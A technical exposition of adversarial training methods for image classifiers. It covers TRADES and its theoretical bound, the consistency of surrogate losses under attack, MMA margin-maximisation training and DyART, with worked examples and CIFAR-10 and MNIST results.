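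The theorem bounds robust error at one radius and at all smaller radii, since robust error cannot rise as the radius shrinks, but it does not bound the error at larger radii. Suppose every positive input is at $3$ on a line, every negative input is at $-3$, and $\varepsilon = 1$. Compare a classifier that switches from $-1$ to $+1$ at zero with one that switches at 1.99. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, the right side of the bound is zero for both, so an objective built from this bound has the same value for both. Yet the first classifier withstands any perturbation smaller than 3, while the second misclassifies all the positive inputs at a radius of 1.02.

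### The training algorithm

To turn the bound into a training objective, Zhang and colleagues dropped $\psi^{-1}$ and replaced $\phi$ with the cross-entropy, which extends the method to more than two classes. They describe this extension as a heuristic, and Theorem 3.1 itself covers only two classes. In the form now in common use, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

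The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The KL divergence measures how much the softmax outputs on the clean and perturbed images differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. The 2019 paper instead uses the cross-entropy between the two outputs as the penalty, with weight $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The perturbation does not affect the entropy, so both penalties give the same attack during training, but their gradients with respect to the network's parameters differ.

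The attack is PGD with the divergence as its loss. It cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value before the first step. On CIFAR-10 they ran 10 steps of size 0.007 at a training radius of 0.031, just under 8/255. On MNIST they ran 40 steps of size 0.01 at a radius of 0.3. They then held the perturbed images fixed and updated the network's parameters to reduce both terms of the objective together.

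Fixed-radius training uses only the cross-entropy of the true label on the perturbed image. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, and a perturbation changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.42, which becomes a penalty of 2.52 at $\beta = 6$. The clean cross-entropy adds 0.41, for a total TRADES loss of 2.93, while the fixed-radius loss at this perturbation is 1.41.

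If the picture shows a dog, the network was wrong on the clean image and the perturbation has corrected it. The TRADES penalty for this change is still 2.52, although the cross-entropy on the perturbed image is only 0.41. An attack that maximises the loss on the true label would choose a different perturbation. TRADES penalises any change in the output, even towards the right answer, and relies on its first term to correct mistakes on clean images. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

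Fixed-radius training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, since a wrong prediction at the worst perturbation always produces a substantial loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may be loose and doesn't show the trade-off between the two kinds of error, though they don't compare the two bounds in Theorem 3.2.

The weight $\beta$ controls that trade-off. When $\beta$ is zero, the objective is the ordinary training objective, and a very large $\beta$ favours a network whose output hardly depends on the image. In the example with alternating intervals, these extremes correspond to the Bayes classifier, which is accurate but fragile, and the constant classifier. The training radius is a separate setting that limits how far the attack may go, while $\beta$ determines how heavily the objective penalizes a change in the output within that distance.

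On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 brought robust accuracy to 50.6% and clean accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the second added only about one. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

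### Results in 2019

For their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network at a radius of 0.031. The table gives accuracies under 20-step PGD at the same radius. Mądry and colleagues trained the fixed-radius network. The last row shows an older method that adds to the clean loss a loss on the perturbed image, measured against the true label.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.031 |
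|---|---|---|
| Fixed-radius training | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Clean loss plus loss on the perturbed image | 85.3% | 45.9% |

With a weight of 1, TRADES had slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than fixed-radius training. With a weight of 6, its robust accuracy was almost 10 points higher than that of fixed-radius training, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy at weight 6 by only 0.2 points, to 56.4%. Most of this robustness also remained under AutoAttack.

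TRADES also outperformed fixed-radius training under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinarily trained network, the TRADES network classified 87.6% of the altered images correctly, against 84.4% for their own fixed-radius network. When they computed perturbations on each of these two robust networks and tested them on the other, TRADES classified 70.1% correctly and the fixed-radius network 66.0%. On MNIST, the two methods were nearly equal, with robust accuracy at a radius of 0.3 of 96.1% for TRADES and 96.0% for fixed-radius training under the same 40-step attack.

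TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The task was to classify small photographs from 200 classes. The organisers scored each defence by the average l2 length of the smallest successful perturbation, which estimates the mean margin and, unlike the CIFAR-10 results, doesn't depend on a single test radius. TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.4%. The attacks came from the five best entries in the attack track, and because they had access only to predicted labels, they may have missed shorter perturbations.

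### Why calibration can fail under attack

Theorem 3.1 uses classification calibration only for unaltered inputs. Several theoretical papers have shown that a calibrated loss is not always a sound substitute for the error count when an adversary can perturb the input.

A surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of score functions whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error rate approaching its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. In ordinary classification the two are equivalent if $f$ can be any function, because the score at each input can then be chosen separately. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that this equivalence fails under attack, because the worst-case loss at $x$ depends on the scores everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and those scores also affect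 the losses at neighbouring inputs.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapt a counterexample from Meunier and colleagues. In a one-dimensional version, the inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 1, both labels are equally likely at every input, and the adversary can move an input by up to 2, which is far enough to reach any other. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible.

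Suppose we minimise the worst-case logistic loss. For a convex loss, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$, which is 1 for the logistic loss, so the minimum is 1. A score of zero everywhere attains it. Now consider the functions

$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } x = 0,\\ -1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The adversary can move any positive input to a point with score $-1/n$ and any negative input to $x = 0$, where the score is $1/n$. Every input then has a score of the wrong sign, and the loss is always $\log_2(1 + e^{1/n})$. This is 1.074 for $n = 10$, 1.007 for $n = 100$ and 1.0007 for $n = 1000$, so the surrogate loss approaches its minimum of 1 as $n$ grows, even though the robust error is 100% for every $n$.

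The example works because a convex loss is so low for scores close to zero. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\phi_\rho(\alpha) = \min(1, \max(1-\alpha/\rho, 0))$, instead falls from 1 at zero to 0 at $\rho$ and is flat on either side. A constant score of $\rho$ has an average loss of 1/2 on this data, because its loss is 0 on positive inputs and 1 on negative ones. The functions $f_n$ have a loss of 1, so minimising the $\rho$-margin loss rules them out. However, the loss is flat for negative scores, so the gradient there is zero and gradient descent cannot correct those mistakes.

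### Which losses survive

The first formal study was *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020). It considered linear classifiers with weights of length 1 and l2 perturbations of size up to $\gamma$. A prediction in this setting is robust only if $y f(x)$ exceeds $\gamma$, so a calibrated loss has to penalise every score between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. When the two labels are about equally likely, the expected value of a convex loss is lowest at scores in that range, and Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust error.

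Some non-convex losses are calibrated there, including the sigmoid loss shifted right by $\beta > 0$, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\beta})$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the TRADES weight). In one simulated dataset, 10.4% of the points lay within 0.1 of the boundary of the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a shifted and clipped version. Bao and colleagues also found an exception for data with little label noise, where convex losses can be calibrated if $\eta$ always stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

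In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) extended the negative result to the losses that adversarial training uses. They proved that the worst case of a convex loss over a ball is not calibrated for many classes of functions, including neural networks with one hidden layer. The worst-case $\rho$-margin loss is calibrated for such networks if their weights can be large enough.

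They also showed that calibration isn't sufficient for consistency. For linear classifiers, no continuous loss of the form $\phi(yf(x))$ is consistent for every distribution. The same holds for its worst-case version if $\phi$ never increases. Their proof starts from points in a disk that a line separates perfectly, then flips labels with a probability that depends on location. The original line remains the most robust linear classifier, but minimising the surrogate gives a quite different one. This contradicted a claim by Bao and colleagues that calibration implies consistency, which they withdrew in a corrigendum.

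Meunier and colleagues allowed $f$ to be any function, not only particular classifiers. They proved that a loss can be calibrated under attack only if zero does not minimise $\tfrac12\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)$. This excludes every convex loss, and also the ordinary sigmoid loss, for which that average is the same at every score. Shifted versions of the sigmoid loss satisfy the condition.

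In the same paper, Meunier and colleagues dispute the definition of error used by Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues, who count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. They object that no convex loss would then be consistent, even without an adversary. If both labels are equally likely at a single input, the score that minimizes a convex loss is zero, which would have an error of 100% when 50% is possible. Meunier and colleagues instead assign a score of zero to one of the classes. Their criticism affects how far one can rely on the earlier proofs, but the negative result for convex losses also holds under Meunier and colleagues' definition.

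Frank and Niles-Weed settled the question for functions of any kind. Under mild conditions on $\phi$, its worst-case version is consistent for all distributions if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \; \tfrac12\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\phi(-\alpha) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The $\rho$-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid meet this condition, but no convex loss does. This result is compatible with the negative theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which covers only linear classifiers. When $f$ must be linear, improving the score at one input can worsen it at another, whatever the loss.

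### When a convex loss is good enough

These theorems require a loss to work for every distribution, including strange ones. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the distribution in the counterexample "fairly atypical". Several results show that convex losses are consistent for more favourable distributions.

The simplest case is data on which some classifier has zero robust error at the radius in question. Meunier and colleagues proved that every loss calibrated in the ordinary sense is then consistent under attack. Inputs of different classes are far enough apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap, so one can again choose the scores separately. The worst-case loss is at least $\phi(0)$ on each misclassified or attackable input, so the robust error is at most the average worst-case loss divided by $\phi(0)$, and it approaches zero as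 the loss does. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are far from that limit. The TRADES network, for example, still has a robust error of about 47% under AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) covers data on which every classifier makes some robust errors. If the data have a probability density, a loss such as the logistic loss is consistent for that distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. Frank shows that this is equivalent to the existence of an optimal attack after which the two classes are equally probable almost nowhere. Consistency therefore depends on the ambiguity left after the attack, which an adversary can create from unambiguous inputs by moving examples of different classes to the same place.

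This makes consistency depend on the perturbation size. Take two classes on a line with Gaussian distributions of equal variance, centred at $-1$ and 1. For a radius below 1, the adversary cannot make the classes coincide, so the best classifier is essentially unique and the logistic loss is consistent. At a radius of 1 or more, the adversary can make the two distributions identical. Always predicting positive is then as good as always predicting negative, so the best classifier is not unique and the logistic loss is not consistent. The 2024 paper also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive radius, and describes the general question as open.

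### What follows for TRADES

Theorem 3.1 still holds, because it is an inequality and makes no claim of consistency, but it doesn't guarantee that lowering the bound leads to the most robust classifier. In the alternating-interval example, the lowest natural error is zero and the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the right side of the bound can never fall below 1/2. The minimiser of the TRADES objective also depends on $\beta$, while the most robust classifier at a given radius does not.

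The theorems on worst-case losses don't apply to TRADES directly, because its penalty compares two outputs rather than an output with a label. But the counterexample with indistinguishable classes shows that the KL form of TRADES is not consistent for all distributions. The clean cross-entropy there is at least $\log 2$ and the KL divergence is at least zero, so the objective cannot go below $\log 2$. As $n$ grows, the outputs of $f_n$ all approach 50%, so the clean cross-entropy approaches $\log 2$ and the KL divergence approaches zero. The functions $f_n$ therefore minimise the objective in the limit, but their robust error is 100%.

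The two-class objective of Zhang and colleagues avoids this failure. With the logistic loss and $\lambda = 1$, its value on $f_n$ approaches 2, while a constant score of 1 gives 1.63. Its penalty depends on the product of the clean and perturbed scores, so it is high when both are near zero. The multi-class penalty in their paper has a similar effect in this example when its weight exceeds 1, because the entropy it includes is highest for undecided outputs. This example doesn't prove that either version is consistent in general.

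The counterexample has limited relevance to photographs at small radii. It requires classes that the adversary can make indistinguishable, and a perturbation of 8/255 rarely makes a clear picture of a ship look like a cat. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey, which is much closer to the counterexample. The theory therefore gives more reason for concern about convex surrogates when the training radius is large, though experiments are needed to show how TRADES behaves at large radii.

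Even a consistent loss would guarantee little about a particular trained network. Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all functions, and training a real network on limited data stops well short of that minimum. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that even with a consistent loss, a classifier with a smaller surrogate loss need not have a smaller error. Guarantees restricted to the functions a model can represent may be more useful. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops such guarantees and cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were consistent only within a restricted class did significantly better than a loss that was consistent over all functions.

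Some experimental evidence suggests that such theory can improve on TRADES. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) derives an adversarial loss from guarantees for restricted classes of functions and reports higher robust and clean accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested. However, the developers of the new loss made this comparison themselves, and the difference in accuracy alone does not show that consistency was the cause, since the losses also differ in how easy they are to optimise.

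## Maximising the distance to the decision boundary

The bound behind TRADES can have the same value for a classifier that barely withstands perturbations at the training radius and for one that withstands perturbations three times as large. In MMA training, Ding and colleagues put the margin, an image's distance to the decision boundary, directly into the objective. Training moves the boundary away from each correctly classified image until the image's margin reaches a ceiling, $d_{\max}$.

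### The ideal objective

Let $S^+$ be the set of training images that the network currently classifies correctly, and $S^-$ the set that it misclassifies. The ideal MMA objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i,y_i)\big) \;+\; c\sum_{j\in S^-} L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x_j,y_j),$$

where $L^{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and the constant $c$ balances the two sums. Misclassified images need a separate loss because their margin is zero, and a small change to the parameters normally leaves it at zero. The margin therefore gives gradient descent no information about how to correct them, but the cross-entropy does.

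The first sum is a hinge loss. An image's cost falls as its margin grows and stays at zero once the margin has reached $d_{\max}$. One can also write the hinge as

$$\max(0,\, d_{\max} - d) = d_{\max} - \min(d,\, d_{\max}).$$

The average of $\min(d, d_{\max})$ over all images is the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to $d_{\max}$, and misclassified images add nothing to it. For $n$ training images with accuracy curve $A(r)$, this gives

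$$\sum_{i \in S^+} \max\big(0,\, d_{\max} - d(x_i,y_i)\big) = |S^+|\, d_{\max} - n\int_0^{d_{\max}} A(r)\,dr.$$

Lowering the hinge sum therefore enlarges the area under the curve, as long as the same images stay correctly classified. In the earlier example, the five images have margins of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20. If $d_{\max}$ is 16, with all distances in units of 1/255, the four correctly classified images have hinge losses of 13, 10, 6 and 0, which add up to 29. The area is 7, and $4 \times 16 - 5 \times 7$ is also 29.

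The hinge sum isn't enough by itself, because it would be zero for a network that misclassified every image. Only the cross-entropy term penalises such a network.

### Average margin and minimum margin

Support vector machines also maximise a margin. A hard-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates the training data without errors and maximises the smallest margin among the examples. Ding and colleagues point out that MMA training maximises the average margin instead.

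Suppose one classifier has margins of 2 and 8 on two images, and another has margins of 4 and 5. The second has the larger minimum margin, 4 against 2, but the first has the larger average, 5 against 4.5. If margins are capped at 6, the averages become 4 and 4.5, so MMA training would favour the second classifier. A lower ceiling gives small margins more influence.

The minimum margin is the largest radius up to which the accuracy curve stays at 100%. A single misclassified training image makes it zero, so it can't distinguish between networks that make any training errors. Ding and colleagues define a version using the smallest margin among correctly classified images, but leave it to future work.

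### Differentiating the margin

Gradient descent on the ideal objective requires the gradient of the margin with respect to the network's parameters. In fixed-radius training, the set of allowed perturbations doesn't depend on the parameters, so Danskin's theorem lets one hold the perturbation fixed when computing the gradient. The margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Because the boundary moves when the parameters change, Danskin's theorem doesn't apply directly to the margin.

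Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest successful perturbation for the current parameters. Theorem 2.1 of Ding and colleagues states that gradient descent on the logit margin loss at $x+\delta^*$ increases the margin, provided the step size is suitable. One can therefore increase the margin by finding $\delta^*$, holding it fixed and lowering the loss at $x+\delta^*$.

Proposition 2.1 gives the exact gradient when the norm and the loss are smooth and $\delta^*$ is unique. Write $L(\delta,\theta)$ for the logit margin loss at $x+\delta$. When the parameters change slightly, $\delta^*$ moves along with the boundary, so $L(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)$ stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

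$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \nabla_\delta L \cdot \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

At the closest boundary point, the norm and the loss must increase in the same direction, or one could slide along the boundary to a shorter perturbation. So $\nabla\|\delta^*\| = \mu \nabla_\delta L$ for some $\mu > 0$, and

$$\nabla_\theta d = \nabla\|\delta^*\| \cdot \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = \mu\, \nabla_\delta L \cdot \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = -\mu\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

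The margin therefore grows as the loss at $\delta^*$ falls. (The formula in Proposition 2.1 lacks the minus sign, but Ding and colleagues' conclusion is correct.) For the l2 norm, $\mu$ is $1/\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2$, so if the loss rises steeply across the boundary, lowering the loss by a given amount moves the boundary only a short distance.

We can check this on the two-pixel linear classifier from the first section, with $f^A = 3x_1$, $f^B = 4x_2 + 0.9$ and the image $(0.8, 0.2)$. Replace the weight 3 with a parameter $w$. The l2 margin is

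$$d = \frac{0.8w - 1.7}{\sqrt{w^2 + 16}},$$

which is 0.14 at $w = 3$. Its derivative there is $0.16 - 0.0168 = 0.1432$. To use the proposition instead, note that the shortest successful perturbation is $(-0.084, 0.112)$, so the boundary point is $(0.716, 0.312)$. The logit margin loss is $4x_2 + 0.9 - wx_1$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ at that point is $-0.716$. The steepness is 5, so the formula gives $0.716/5 = 0.1432$, the same answer.

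Evaluating the loss at the boundary matters because the same calculation at the clean image would give $0.8/5 = 0.16$. The two results differ by 0.0168 because a larger $w$ also makes the logits change faster with the input. In the extreme case, multiplying all the logits by ten lowers the loss at the clean image without changing the margin or the loss at the boundary, which stays at zero.

Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are not smooth everywhere, and neither is the l-infinity norm. Proposition 2.2 gives a weaker result for these cases. If $\delta^*$ is unique, there is a direction in which a small change to the parameters lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and enlarges the margin. Uniqueness matters because, if two boundary points were equally close to the input, moving the boundary away at one could bring it closer at the other.

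Earlier methods estimated the margin from the clean image alone. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximated the distance to the boundary with a wrong class $j$ by

$$\frac{f^y(x) - f^j(x)}{\|\nabla_x f^y(x) - \nabla_x f^j(x)\|_q},$$

with $q = 1$ for l-infinity perturbations and $q = 2$ for l2. This is exact for a linear classifier but can be far off when the network bends between the image and the boundary. The exact gradient of this estimate would involve costly second derivatives, so they held the denominator fixed when updating the parameters, as Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) explain in *Does simple trump complex?* In the two-pixel example, this gives the inaccurate value of 0.16. Ding and colleagues report that such first-order methods had not achieved strong robustness.

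### The training algorithm

Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the logit margin loss unstable in practice, because they jump whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. They replaced the largest wrong-class logit with a smooth version of the maximum, which gives the soft logit margin loss:

$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}}(x,y) = \log\sum_{j\neq y}\exp f^j(x) - f^y(x).$$

For a cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the logit margin loss is $-1$ and the soft version is $-0.69$. The soft loss is never lower than the logit margin loss, and with $K$ classes it is higher by at most $\log(K-1)$, which is 2.2 for ten classes. The soft loss therefore reaches zero at or before the true boundary, so the distance to this soft boundary is a lower bound on the margin.

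The soft loss equals $\log\frac{1-p_y}{p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the network's probability for the true class, so it is zero where $p_y = 1/2$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $1-p_y$ times the gradient of the soft loss. On the soft boundary this factor is 1/2, so lowering one loss there also lowers the other. MMA training can therefore use ordinary cross-entropy throughout, evaluated at the nearest point where $p_y$ has fallen to 1/2.

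The algorithm finds that point in two stages. Suppose it has stored a radius of 6/255 for an image. It first runs PGD on the soft loss at that radius, with 10 steps on CIFAR-10 or 40 on MNIST. If the perturbed image fools the network, the boundary must lie between the clean and perturbed images. A bisection search then tries half the perturbation, 3/255, and moves outwards or inwards depending on the sign of the loss. After ten halvings, it locates the crossing along this line to within 0.006/255. If PGD fails to fool the network, the search continues further out in the same direction, up to 1.05 times $d_{\max}$.

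The length of the resulting perturbation becomes the image's stored radius for the next pass through the training data, so each image has its own training radius, which changes as the network does. Even with a maximum radius of $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, an image whose margin is 3/255 is trained at about 3/255, whereas fixed-radius training at 32/255 would use the full radius from the start.

The final training loss adds cross-entropy on the clean images, with a weight of 1/3:

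$$L = \frac13\sum_{i}L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i,y_i) + \frac23\Big[\sum_{i\in S^+,\; d_i < d_{\max}} L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i) + \sum_{j\in S^-}L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x_j,y_j)\Big].$$

Here $d_i$ is the estimated margin of image $i$. The table shows what this means for the five example images when $d_{\max}$ is 16/255.

| Margin, in units of 1/255 | Contribution to the training loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (misclassified) | Clean cross-entropy, weight 1 |
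| 3, 6 and 10 | Clean cross-entropy, weight 1/3, and cross-entropy at a perturbation of that size, weight 2/3 |
| 20 | Clean cross-entropy, weight 1/3 |

In early experiments on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues tried the weight pairs (1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3). The first pair worked best, and they used it in all later experiments, including those on MNIST.

This algorithm only approximates gradient descent on the ideal objective. PGD may find a poor direction, and the bisection searches only along that direction, so the resulting perturbation can be longer than the shortest one that reaches the boundary. Lowering the loss at a more distant boundary point does not necessarily enlarge the margin. The soft boundary introduces the opposite error, underestimating the margin. For example, an image with a probability of 0.4 for the true class and 0.3 for each of two others is correctly classified,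 but its soft margin is zero because the true class has a probability below 0.5.

The algorithm also drops the multiplier $\mu$. Suppose the loss rises ten times as steeply at the boundary near one image as near another. Lowering both losses by the same amount then enlarges the first image's margin by only a tenth as much. The exact gradient of the average margin would therefore give that image a tenth of the weight, but MMA training weights the two equally. Each image's own update has the right direction, but the sum over a batch can differ from the direction that raises the average margin fastest.

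### Why MMA training needs a clean loss

The ideal objective does not include the clean loss for correctly classified images. Ding and colleagues added it because networks trained without it had a nearly flat loss around each image. A flat loss gives PGD little guidance, so the attack finds poor perturbations during training. To measure the flatness, they ran PGD at 8/255 on 50 training and 50 test images, kept the perturbations that failed to cause a misclassification, and plotted the logit margin loss along the line from each clean image to its perturbed copy. The curves were flatter than those of a network trained at a fixed 8/255.

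The flatness is understandable because, without the clean loss, a correctly classified image affects training only through a point on the boundary. Nothing in the objective then directly keeps the loss at the image well below the loss at the boundary.

A flat loss also weakens the attacks used in evaluation. Ding and colleagues measured this with the transfer gap, the drop in robust accuracy from adding transfer attacks to PGD attacks on the network itself. The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255.

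| | Without clean loss | With clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 84.4% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255, direct PGD attacks | 53.70% | 50.20% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255, transfer attacks added | 46.31% | 47.18% |
| Transfer gap at 8/255 | 7.39 points | 3.02 points |
| Mean robust accuracy, 4/255 to 32/255, transfer attacks added | 21.1% | 22.5% |

The network without the clean loss appears more robust under direct attacks alone, but is slightly less robust when transfer attacks are included. A second pair of networks with a different random seed had transfer gaps of 8.9 and 2.3 points, so the effect of the clean loss on the gap seems reliable. The gain in robustness is less certain, because in the second pair the clean loss raised mean robust accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.2 points.

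The loss on clean images reduces clean accuracy, which may seem odd. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper loss lets PGD find stronger perturbations during training, which shifts the emphasis from clean accuracy to robustness.

The clean loss doesn't eliminate the transfer gap. At 16/255, the first network trained with it still had a gap of 11.1 points, compared with 0.04 points for a network trained at a fixed 8/255. On MNIST, the gaps at a radius of 0.3 were below 2 points with or without the clean loss, so the gap depends on the dataset as well as the objective.

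### How large the margins become

Ding and colleagues also estimated margins directly, using an attack that searches for the smallest successful l2 perturbation. The table shows the results for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on networks trained with l2 perturbations.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Mean margin | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
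| Fixed radius, 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

Fixed-radius training at 2.5 produced the largest mean margin, ahead of MMA training. Its network misclassifies about a third of the images, but the images on which it is robust have very large margins. Capping the margins doesn't reverse the order. The areas under the two accuracy curves up to a radius of 2.5 are about equal, at 1.02, and the fixed-radius network still has the higher accuracy at that radius. But on MNIST, MMA training reached a mean l2 margin of 2.76, compared with at most 2.54 for any fixed radius.

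On CIFAR-10, MMA training produced a more even distribution of margins and much higher clean accuracy at a similar mean margin. The same pattern appeared on 500 training images whose margins Ding and colleagues tracked throughout training. At the end, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 in the network trained at a fixed perturbation size of 2.5, compared with 20.4% in the MMA network.

### DyART

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how the boundary moves relative to each image during training. They define its speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin changes. If $\theta'(t)$ is the current rate of change of the parameters, the speed is

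$$s = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x L\|_q}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\cdot\theta'(t),$$

where the logit margin loss $L$ and its gradients are evaluated at the closest boundary point. A positive speed means that the margin is growing. The result also holds for the l-infinity norm, with $q = 1$, which Proposition 2.1 doesn't cover. In the two-pixel example, $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is 7. Lowering the constant 0.9 in the logit of class B to 0.8 raises the l-infinity margin from $0.7/7$ to $0.8/7$, as the formula predicts.

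Xu and colleagues used the formula to examine single steps of fixed-radius training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They started from two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch being trained on. The network uses the same parameters for every image, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. Each figure comes from one update on one batch, so it doesn't measure how often later updates restore the lost margin.

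Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training or DyART, minimises the cross-entropy on clean images plus a weighted cost on the margins. For an image with margin $R$, the cost is

$$h(R) = \begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp(-\alpha R) & \text{if } R < r_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $r_0$ plays the same role as $d_{\max}$ in MMA training. The slope of the cost is $-\exp(-\alpha R)$, so smaller margins receive more weight, especially when $\alpha$ is large. An update that cannot enlarge every margin is therefore more likely to enlarge the small ones.

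DyART also keeps the multiplier $1/\|\nabla_x L\|_q$ that MMA training drops. Xu and colleagues argue that without it, MMA training's updates don't properly follow the gradient of the margin.

To find the closest boundary point, they adapted FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack. The original attack approximates the boundary with every wrong class separately, so each iteration needs one backward pass per class. DyART replaces these boundaries with a single soft one, where

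$$f^y(x) - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\big(\tau f^j(x)\big) = 0,$$

and each iteration then needs only one backward pass. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the soft boundary of MMA training. Xu and colleagues used $\tau = 5$, which reduces the largest possible gap in logits between the soft and exact boundaries from 2.2 to 0.44 for ten classes.

The search is still approximate. With 20 iterations, about 95% of the points it found lay close to the soft boundary and had gradients of mostly the right sign, and training discarded the rest. A stricter test of whether a point is locally the closest would have required far more iterations. The margin term needs correctly classified images, so Xu and colleagues began with 10 epochs of ordinary training, which they call burn-in.

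The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10 for a large residual network under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm. The fixed-radius and TRADES networks were trained at 8/255, and every method's settings were chosen for its accuracy at that radius.

| Training method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 85.7% | 79.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
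| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |

DyART has about the same clean accuracy as fixed-radius training and is more robust at every radius, although the difference at 2/255 is within the variation between runs. It is more accurate than TRADES up to 8/255 and slightly less accurate beyond. The mean capped margin up to 16/255, approximated from the table, is about 8.6/255 for both DyART and TRADES and 8.3/255 for fixed-radius training. So DyART, which measures margins explicitly, did no better on average than TRADES, which doesn't, though it lost less clean accuracy. MMA training reached only 44.0% accuracy at 8/255 in the same comparison.

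On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, DyART had the highest accuracy at every radius tested. At 8/255 it reached 18.0%, compared with 16.8% for TRADES and 16.5% for fixed-radius training. It also had the highest clean accuracy, 49.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding synthetic training images raised DyART's clean accuracy to 93.7% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 63.9%.

DyART's heavier weighting of images with small margins explains little of its advantage over MMA training. The weighting was nearly uniform in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, where $\alpha$ was 3 and the threshold $r_0$ was 16/255, or about 0.063. The weight $\exp(-\alpha R)$ fell from 1 for an image on the boundary to 0.83 for an image at the threshold.

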